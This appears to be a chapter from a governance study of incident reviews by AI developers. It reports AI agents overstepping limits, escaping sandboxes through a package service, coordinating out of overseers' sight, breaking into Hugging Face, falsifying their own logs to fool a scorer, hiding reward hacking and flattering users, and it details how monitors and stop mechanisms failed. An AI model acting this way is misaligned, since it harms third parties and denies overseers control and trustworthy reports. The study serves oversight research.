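Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), a commentator on online learning, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do give one criterion for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. The threshold may already be close by that criterion, since in OpenAI's own tests in September, Astra could sometimes get past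 its monitors when testers pushed it to try.

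## Reviews of incidents with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Most of the failures that AI developers have publicly described did not involve a capability threshold. In four accounts from May 2025 to October 2026, OpenAI described a chatbot that flattered its users and an agent that ignored limits on its work, Anthropic described test runs that reached real organisations, and Google described a training error that made a model less likely to mention cheating. All three companies drew lessons, but few of those lessons took the form of triggers.

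### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

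OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) came out four days later and is unusually frank about the decision to launch. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the good scores, despite the testers' unease, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

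In hindsight, the testers' unease seems more telling than it was at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not report how often testers had disliked an update that turned out fine. Their doubts in April carried little information if they were uneasy about every update, but overriding them was a serious mistake if they had never objected before.

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behaviour problems, "such as hallucination, deception, reliability, and personality", as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. Until then, only safety tests could block a launch, and those mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

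The promise includes an action but no measure and no decision owner. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides when their impressions conflict with the scores, as they did in April. A launch committee could hear a tester's worry, judge it minor, release the model and still have kept the promise. OpenAI rightly points out that these behaviours are hard to quantify, but it could still have named a decision owner. It could also have counted objections, for instance by requiring an executive to give written reasons for any launch that two testers opposed.

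The other promises were a mix of action items and resolutions. Adding sycophancy tests to the launch process is an action item, and so is listing known limitations in the notes for each update, which any user can check. The promises to value hands-on testing "more" and to add a round of testing with volunteers "in some cases" are resolutions.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later, partly because of deception, one of the four behaviours it had listed. This is the clearest sign that it came to act on the main promise. The alignment evaluation in its GPT-6 Astra safety overview can block internal use, so it also applies earlier than the barrier promised in 2025. But by then the break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI stronger reasons to be strict, so the 2025 promise may have contributed little.

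### A pause in access to a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to an unreleased model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During use, it did things that none of the company's launch tests had covered. Staff once told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public contest it was working on called for results to be posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six record-setting entries later cited it.

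OpenAI paused access to the model. By the time it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, it had completed four action items and restored limited access. Staff had built new tests from the failures they had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, added a monitor, and given users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that models which did better on the new tests later behaved more safely in use. Hospital reviews almost never offer evidence of that sort.

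The monitor comes close to a trigger. It examines the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. If it detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work after judging the alarm false. The default is sound, since the session stays paused until somebody acts. But the decision owner is the user, who knows the task best and, like a pilot on an unstable approach, has the most to gain from carrying on.

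Before restoring access, staff reran a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. The National Patient Safety Foundation advises reviewers to score events by what could plausibly have happened. By that standard, this event was more serious than its outcome, though perhaps still minor because only one machine was at risk.

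The rerun served as a condition for restarting, but OpenAI does not describe a pass mark set before the results came in, name anyone who approved the return, or state what would lead to another pause. It writes that developers need the ability to pause or roll back "when problems emerge", but does not specify how many problems, how serious they must be, or who decides.

OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. The next day, it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened during a test with no such monitor running. The company had applied its lesson about monitoring to staff use of one model but not to that test.

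### Anthropic's search of its test records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On Thursday 23 July 2026, staff began searching for cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. They stopped all such tests the same day, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July.

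Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Six of 141,006 runs had reached the systems of three real organisations. In each of the six, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed anything.

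Anthropic cites blameless review as its reason for approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it could easily have shifted responsibility to the contractor involved. Its promises to expand its monitoring of test records, improve its investigation tools, and do "more rigorous assurance work" with suppliers were less impressive, because they only state intentions. Two other statements were easier to check. Anthropic said that it would publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week and that it was discussing an outside review with METR. It announced the transcript's release on 9 September, which was about five weeks late if it had not already published it.

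A month after the first account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported much more definite changes. The company had paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while staff built a classifier to monitor them as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Of the changes promised in the four cases, this comes closest to a complete trigger, because it stops the task immediately, without waiting for anyone's decision. The published description omits who receives the alert and what that person must establish before the test may run again.

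Anthropic also asked outside testers to adopt several practices, some of which address specific faults in the July incidents. Before each evaluation, testers should verify that the environment is sealed. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may be false. By September, Anthropic had set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

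### What Anthropic corrected in September

In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR's outside review, before the reviewers had started. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

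Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

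One correction addresses a case of outcome bias. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same session, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. July's reviewers had only that one outcome to go on, though they did warn against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

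The choice of explanation matters because a misconfigured test calls for rules about sealing test environments, while a reckless model calls for rules about training and release. After revising its view, Anthropic added tests modelled on the incidents to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the lower figure is, because the simulation may not predict behaviour in real systems. That justifies caution about the figure, but a test like this becomes a trigger only when the company sets a rate above which it will hold a model back.

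Staff also checked whether the company's monitors would have caught the incidents. The new live monitors caught them reliably, but a monitor that reviews models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried Anthropic most. A full back-test would also cover sessions without incidents.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has applied the lesson to its longer-term plans. In November, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap contained no goal for alignment.

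### A penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. If training punishes a model for mentioning shortcuts, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them. Google found this in one of its training runs, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

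Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features associated with hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often. The run was small and did not contribute to any product.

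Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The finding supports that rule well, but a prohibition does little to prevent an accident, and here nobody had decided to penalise the reasoning. To catch similar accidents, Google would need software that checks whether a penalty can reach the reasoning, and a rule about what happens to a run that fails the check.

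Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake, and its response was closer to this. In spring 2026, it found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Because of this and a backlog of other faults, in April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only once they were fixed. It also added technical measures to make accidental training on the reasoning less likely. The hospitals' action hierarchy ranks such measures above a written policy.

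Critics, including Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, judged the lapse more harshly. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* grants that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on readable reasoning, and it does not treat the lapses as typical of the company's safety work. It credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem.

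### Sorting the promises

| Incident | Closest to a trigger | Action items | Resolutions | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Add sycophancy tests, list known limitations | Value hands-on testing more | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception |
| Long-running model | Monitor pauses a session until the user decides | Build tests from the failures, retrain the model, give users a better view | Keep narrowing the gap between tests and use | No serious circumvention in several weeks, by OpenAI's account |
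| Claude's cybersecurity tests | Classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human | Publish a transcript, harden test environments, add pre-release tests | Expand monitoring, do more rigorous work with suppliers | Classifier in use by 31 August, METR agreement signed by 9 September |
| Penalty on Gemini's reasoning | Ban on penalising what a model writes in its reasoning | None reported | None reported | Too recent to judge |

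Timing explains some of the differences between the rows. OpenAI published its GPT-4o review a week after the rollout ended, and Anthropic published its July review a week after its search began, so both had more plans than results to report. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model after the repairs. A company that waits until then can list only the tasks it finished, so its completion rate will look perfect even if it abandoned others.

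Outsiders learn more when a developer publishes an early account and then a later one, because they can compare the two. Anthropic's three posts allow this comparison, and they show vague promises becoming working controls within about a month. They also show how unreliable a review written in one week can be, since Anthropic missed an incident and misjudged the cause in the first post. A developer that bases permanent rules on its first review risks fixing the wrong fault. It could adopt a temporary stop at once, as Anthropic did on the first day of its search, and set a date to decide what should replace it.

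### The failures that nobody writes up

Developers choose which failures to publish, and outside events exposed several of these failures or prompted the company to look for them. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, and the long-running model left an entry on a public website. Anthropic started its search because a rival had disclosed a break-in. By then, the earliest incident was about six months old and still undiscovered. A failure is much less likely to be reviewed if it leaves no public trace and nobody thinks to look for it. The number of reviews a company publishes is therefore a poor guide to how many failures it has had, and a company with several reviews may simply have looked harder.

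Near misses get the least attention. Of the four cases, Google's training run comes closest to a near miss, since it affected no product. Anthropic mentions others only in passing. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking. In its internal tests, it found that models had used faults in the isolation of several environments, without compromising anything outside. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The dismissed warnings are very similar to the invented case of the six closed alerts, and they take up a few lines in a long post.

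A full review of those dismissed warnings could have shown how many there were, what share proved correct, and how long each reviewer had to check one. A developer needs these figures to set a threshold that staff will not learn to ignore. It cannot get them from incidents alone, because incidents include only the warnings that turned out to matter.

Outside reviewers can reduce the problem of selection if they have access to more than the company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of the company's August report for METR, was based only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The agreement on the cybersecurity incidents is much broader. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees,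 who may share confidential information.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto what the team publishes but can require it to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

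Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. An investigation of past incidents should lose less to redaction, because much of what outsiders need is a record of who saw which warning and when, which is of little use to a competitor.

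## The Hugging Face incident: warnings, decisions and new rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which a model tries to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using models this way. Many copies of the models worked on the test as separate agents in sealed environments. Some found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, then used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test, and took credentials, source code and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

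On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a long technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had done similar things in May and June, and staff had seen some of it. We can use the dates in the technical report to trace four decisions and ask what each person knew at the time.

### Late May: a team sees forbidden communication

In May, OpenAI gave some agents training tasks that they could not complete because they could not access the files they needed. On 12 May, one agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet from environments that were supposed to have no access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as instances of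 the forbidden internet access.

OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know the message board existed.

An environment that should have had no internet access had it, and anyone could establish this without judging the model's intentions. A simple rule, missing here, could have required the team to report the breach the same day to a named person outside the team, who would stop the affected runs until someone had closed the route. Without that person, word of the breach did not get beyond the people who had noticed it.

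The team may have had good reason to think it minor. OpenAI writes that most of the cheating it finds in training involves looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, so another agent looking for a file online probably wouldn't have stood out. The company does not report how many other oddities its teams noticed that month. If there were many, the one that mattered would have been hard to pick out. This is a reason to base a rule on whether an agent crossed a boundary rather than on how alarmed somebody felt.

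### 27 June: an alert, and the run continues

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a security tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to the ExploitGym agents, which were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

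The people monitoring the test detected the activity and diagnosed it correctly, but then made the wrong decision. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they would have expected to see hacking, which may be why the alert seemed harmless once they had explained it. But OpenAI had assigned each agent a target inside the test, and the agents were probing a network outside it. A rule written beforehand could have required stopping any run whose agents attacked anything other than their assigned target.

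It is also unclear who, if anyone, decided to let the run continue. Staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but if nobody with authority over the test considered that advice, the run continued by default. The agents kept control of the service for eight more days.

OpenAI's technical report covers this decision in one short paragraph and omits the alert from its table of key events. The blog post doesn't mention the alert at all. That is a pity, because other developers could probably learn more from this decision than from any other part of the incident. The people on call had found out what the agents were doing two weeks before the break-in.

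### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a quick restart

Late on 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other changes that suggested an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

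The leaders responsible for the response knew about the takeover but did not understand that agents had been communicating, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. So they repaired the service much as they might have for an ordinary break-in, by fixing its security weaknesses. The agents still tended to look for a way out when a task seemed impossible, and they still faced the tests that had given them reason to try.

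There was no restart condition, and nobody had to confirm that one was met. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. A sensible condition would have required someone to ask why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how, and to watch the first new runs closely. The logs also showed a small warning on 6 July, after the rebuild, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. Someone checking a restart condition might have found these attempts and asked what was still trying to connect to those addresses.

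### 19 and 20 July: detection and shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package service. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machines running the service.

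The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised them, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Apparently nobody had a complete list of where the models were running, and a rule that orders a halt is of little use without one.

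### Missing rules or a careless culture

Two employees emailed OpenAI executives months before the incident to say that the company was not doing enough about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. They were worried about weak monitoring of the newest models during tests, as 杨 (2026) explains in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same story. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the two employees say that no extra controls followed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns.

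If the employees' account is right, this decision differs from the other four because the executives had heard the concern, had the authority to act on it, and chose to keep to the schedule. Giving the alert a better owner would not have changed their decision, but a standing condition might have, such as a rule that no test of a new model may run unless its monitoring is working. The executives would then have had to break or waive a rule rather than decline a suggestion.

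David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, sees the underlying problem as culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. The events of 27 June partly support him, since people who had the facts let the run continue. But he also wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants, and much of that rigour consists of rules with deadlines that a plant manager cannot set aside. A culture of care probably needs such rules, if only because a junior employee on a weekend shift should not need courage to stop an expensive test.

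Another view is that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, points out that employees made safety decisions at every step, including how quickly to resume tests after a partial repair. It argues that state attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI about exactly this kind of decision, so the nonprofit has to answer for how the company handled them. This makes the nonprofit's board accountable but does less to improve the decision to restart, because a board that hears about a restart only after it has gone wrong can only judge it.

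### What OpenAI promised in August

Most of OpenAI's plan consists of security action items, such as stricter limits on network access and stronger isolation for code that models write. Some were complete by 26 August and others were under way. The plan also contains a rule that comes close to a full trigger. OpenAI now has monitors that check models' reasoning and actions and page staff, day or night, about the most severe findings. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

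| Part | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Open in August |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Signs of dangerous behaviour, such as a breach of a critical security boundary | The full list |
| Measure | A monitor that reads reasoning and actions | How often it is wrong |
| Threshold | The "most severe" alerts | What makes an alert severe |
| Action | Pause the relevant activity | Whether that means one agent or a whole test |
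| Decision owner | The safety, security and research staff who are paged | Who decides if they disagree |
| Deadline | 30 minutes after the page | |
| Default action | Pause, unless staff show that the alert is false | What happens if nobody answers |
| Restart condition | None | Who approves a restart, and on what evidence |
| Review date | None | |

The rule's best feature is that it reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. People who want to continue a test have half an hour to prove that the alert is wrong. Staff who are unsure no longer have to persuade others before they can stop a test.

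It would probably have led to a pause on 19 July before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something, so an alert at 12:03 would have reached them by 12:33, and the pause would have come by 13:03. That leaves a margin of 100 minutes, although the estimate assumes that the alert would have counted as severe, and the alert came from a different monitoring tool.

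The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. Staff investigated that alert, found its cause and concluded that the run could continue. They might have called it a false positive because they had explained it, and people often close an alert once they understand it, even though agents really were attacking the network. OpenAI could remove the doubt by defining a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen or that the agents had permission to do. Staff could then not dismiss an alert just because they knew its cause.

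False alarms could also weaken the rule. Half an hour is a short time to prove anything about an agent that has been working for days, so staff who follow the rule strictly will stop many harmless runs. OpenAI published no figure for how often that happens. If it happens several times a night, the people on call may start to ignore the rule, as pilots often ignore the go-around criteria.

The rest of the plan mostly describes rules that OpenAI still meant to write. It was developing severity levels for suspicious behaviour, with a response for each level. It also promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and approving a return to normal. These decision rights had been unclear in May, June and July, so OpenAI had still not acted on the most important part of the lesson when the review came out. OpenAI also said it would enforce thresholds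 during reinforcement learning to separate misbehaviour that calls for immediate containment from misbehaviour that staff can correct during the run or before the next one, but it gave no numbers.

One firmer rule at OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule works like a limiting condition at a reactor, and it also addresses the complaint that the two employees had made months earlier.

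### From August's plan to automatic stops

The plan faced its first serious test within a month. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, and the mechanism that should have stopped it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training. The failure of the stop mechanism is more worrying than the escape, because every rule about halting a model depends on someone being able to halt it. A company can test its stop mechanism in a drill, which is much safer than discovering during an incident that it doesn't work.

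OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training eight days later. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put the practices into effect. The guidelines are nevertheless more specific about authority than the August plan. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a senior group reviews the safety case for each training run. Its members include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Before the review, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer.

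The guidelines also fill two gaps in the 30-minute rule. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. And if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts a plan to pause all training that depends on that safety case. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. This could make leaders more careful, but it could also give them a reason to hope that nobody classifies an awkward event as an incident.

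In October, OpenAI described a new offline environment for training and testing. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environment before it resumed frontier training. The results covered escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These were also the main things the agents had managed to do in July, so the exercise at least looked for the right failures.

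Control Room followed on 9 November, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news index. It is a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research machines. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. Stopping output is a good default action for such a failure. The central list of jobs should also prevent a repeat of late July, when staff found a forgotten version of the model after they thought they had finished.

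On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The team needed this rule in late May, but it came almost six months after the first observation and four after the break-in.

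| Decision | Later rule that bears on it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees internet access | Work stops automatically when monitoring detects it | The monitoring has to notice |
| 27 June: the run continues | Pause unless the alert is false, and pause automatically if nobody responds | Staff may dismiss an alert because they can explain it |
| 7 July: tests resume | Safety case, dissenting report and vetoes | The guidelines require these for training runs, and this was a restart of tests |
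| 19 July: hours pass before the shutdown | Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | People still have to decide |

OpenAI's remedy for the 7 July restart is its weakest. The July break-in happened after OpenAI had already stopped the tests once and restarted them too soon. Yet OpenAI has put most of its effort into stopping models quickly, which is natural because it was slow to stop them during the incident.

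### How much hindsight is in the review

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had specifically improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred, "using the hindsight of our investigation". A monitor adjusted to find one set of events will naturally find them when staff run it on those events again. The incident of 20 September, which happened after the adjustment, would make a fairer test.

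The claim also leaves out false alarms, which a back-test should measure too. OpenAI searched millions of past training and test records during its investigation, so it could presumably count how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the page in July would have been the only one that night or one of fifty. A page also doesn't guarantee a pause, since staff received a correct alert on 27 June and the run continued.

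A second piece of evidence is somewhat better. OpenAI already offered customers of its coding agent an automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks risky actions before they happen. Staff tested it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run they tried. OpenAI does not describe adjusting the reviewer to the incident first. It calls the experiments preliminary and again gives no false-alarm rate.

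In its technical report, OpenAI writes that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it writes that they "should have". "Could have" means only that a different outcome was possible, while "should have" implies that staff ought to have acted sooner. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the mention of hindsight, because what staff should have done depends on what they knew at the time, and they did nothing wrong if the signals became clear only later.

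OpenAI does not say which signals it means, and "could have" fits some better than others. It seems right for late May, when a team saw something that resembled a common and mostly harmless kind of cheating. For 27 June, "should have" is closer. Staff could see that agents were attacking a network outside their test even without knowing about Hugging Face, though their decision is easier to understand because it was a hacking test. "Should have" fits the restart on 7 July most clearly. The tests resumed two days after responders found that something had seized control of a central service, and there was still no explanation of why agents had done it.

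Hindsight can also lead a company to excuse itself, as Roese and Vohs suggested of people who had control over an event. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is hard to accept, because all three were common in OpenAI's own systems by the end of June and staff had already seen them combine. According to OpenAI's own figures, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

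### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on the company's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 records of individual agents that included their reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

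They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to steal. Many already had the answer they were supposed to find but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

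In about 7% of the records, agents had disguised some of their own actions, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples the researchers found were small trials aimed at the scorer, not at people. Still, a trigger that depends on a log may not fire if agents can falsify the log, and these agents had learned to falsify parts of theirs. OpenAI's September guidelines call for records that nobody can alter.

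OpenAI gave the researchers generous access by industry standards, and later expanded it. On their first visit, it supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided a much fuller set. If they had made only one short visit, they would have seen only the records OpenAI selected.

The scope was narrow, however. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, the events in May, and the takeover of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. No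 outsider therefore examined any of the four human decisions. Everything publicly known about who saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI or employees who spoke to reporters.

There are several reasons to doubt how independent the work was, most of which the researchers disclose. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from removals marked in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They say that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the researchers without their noticing.

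The researchers admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them on the questions they answered. But investigators who depend on developers' invitations have a motive to soften their reports, which crash investigators do not have.

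### Who should investigate the next incident

METR had proposed in July what an independent inquiry into a misbehaving model should cover, and Wijk and colleagues list the parts that their agreement with OpenAI left out. An inquiry into root causes would also cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address these gaps. They call for experiments to trace how a serious failure arose in training, and for the company to publish the findings and the postmortem, but OpenAI's own researchers would do the work.

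In November, OpenAI began to give outside groups longer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols for the assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, and publication, all of which matter to an investigator's independence. The assessors study the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring. Much of this was out of scope in August, but the assessments still don't cover why an on-call engineer or an executive let a test continue.

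An investigator with legal powers could ask that question. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates air accidents. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, decides for itself what to examine, and publishes its conclusions without needing the airline's permission. It cannot fine anyone or write regulations, and courts do not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to speak openly. A similar body for AI could have interviewed the staff who handled the alert on 27 June and found out who approved the restart on 7 July.

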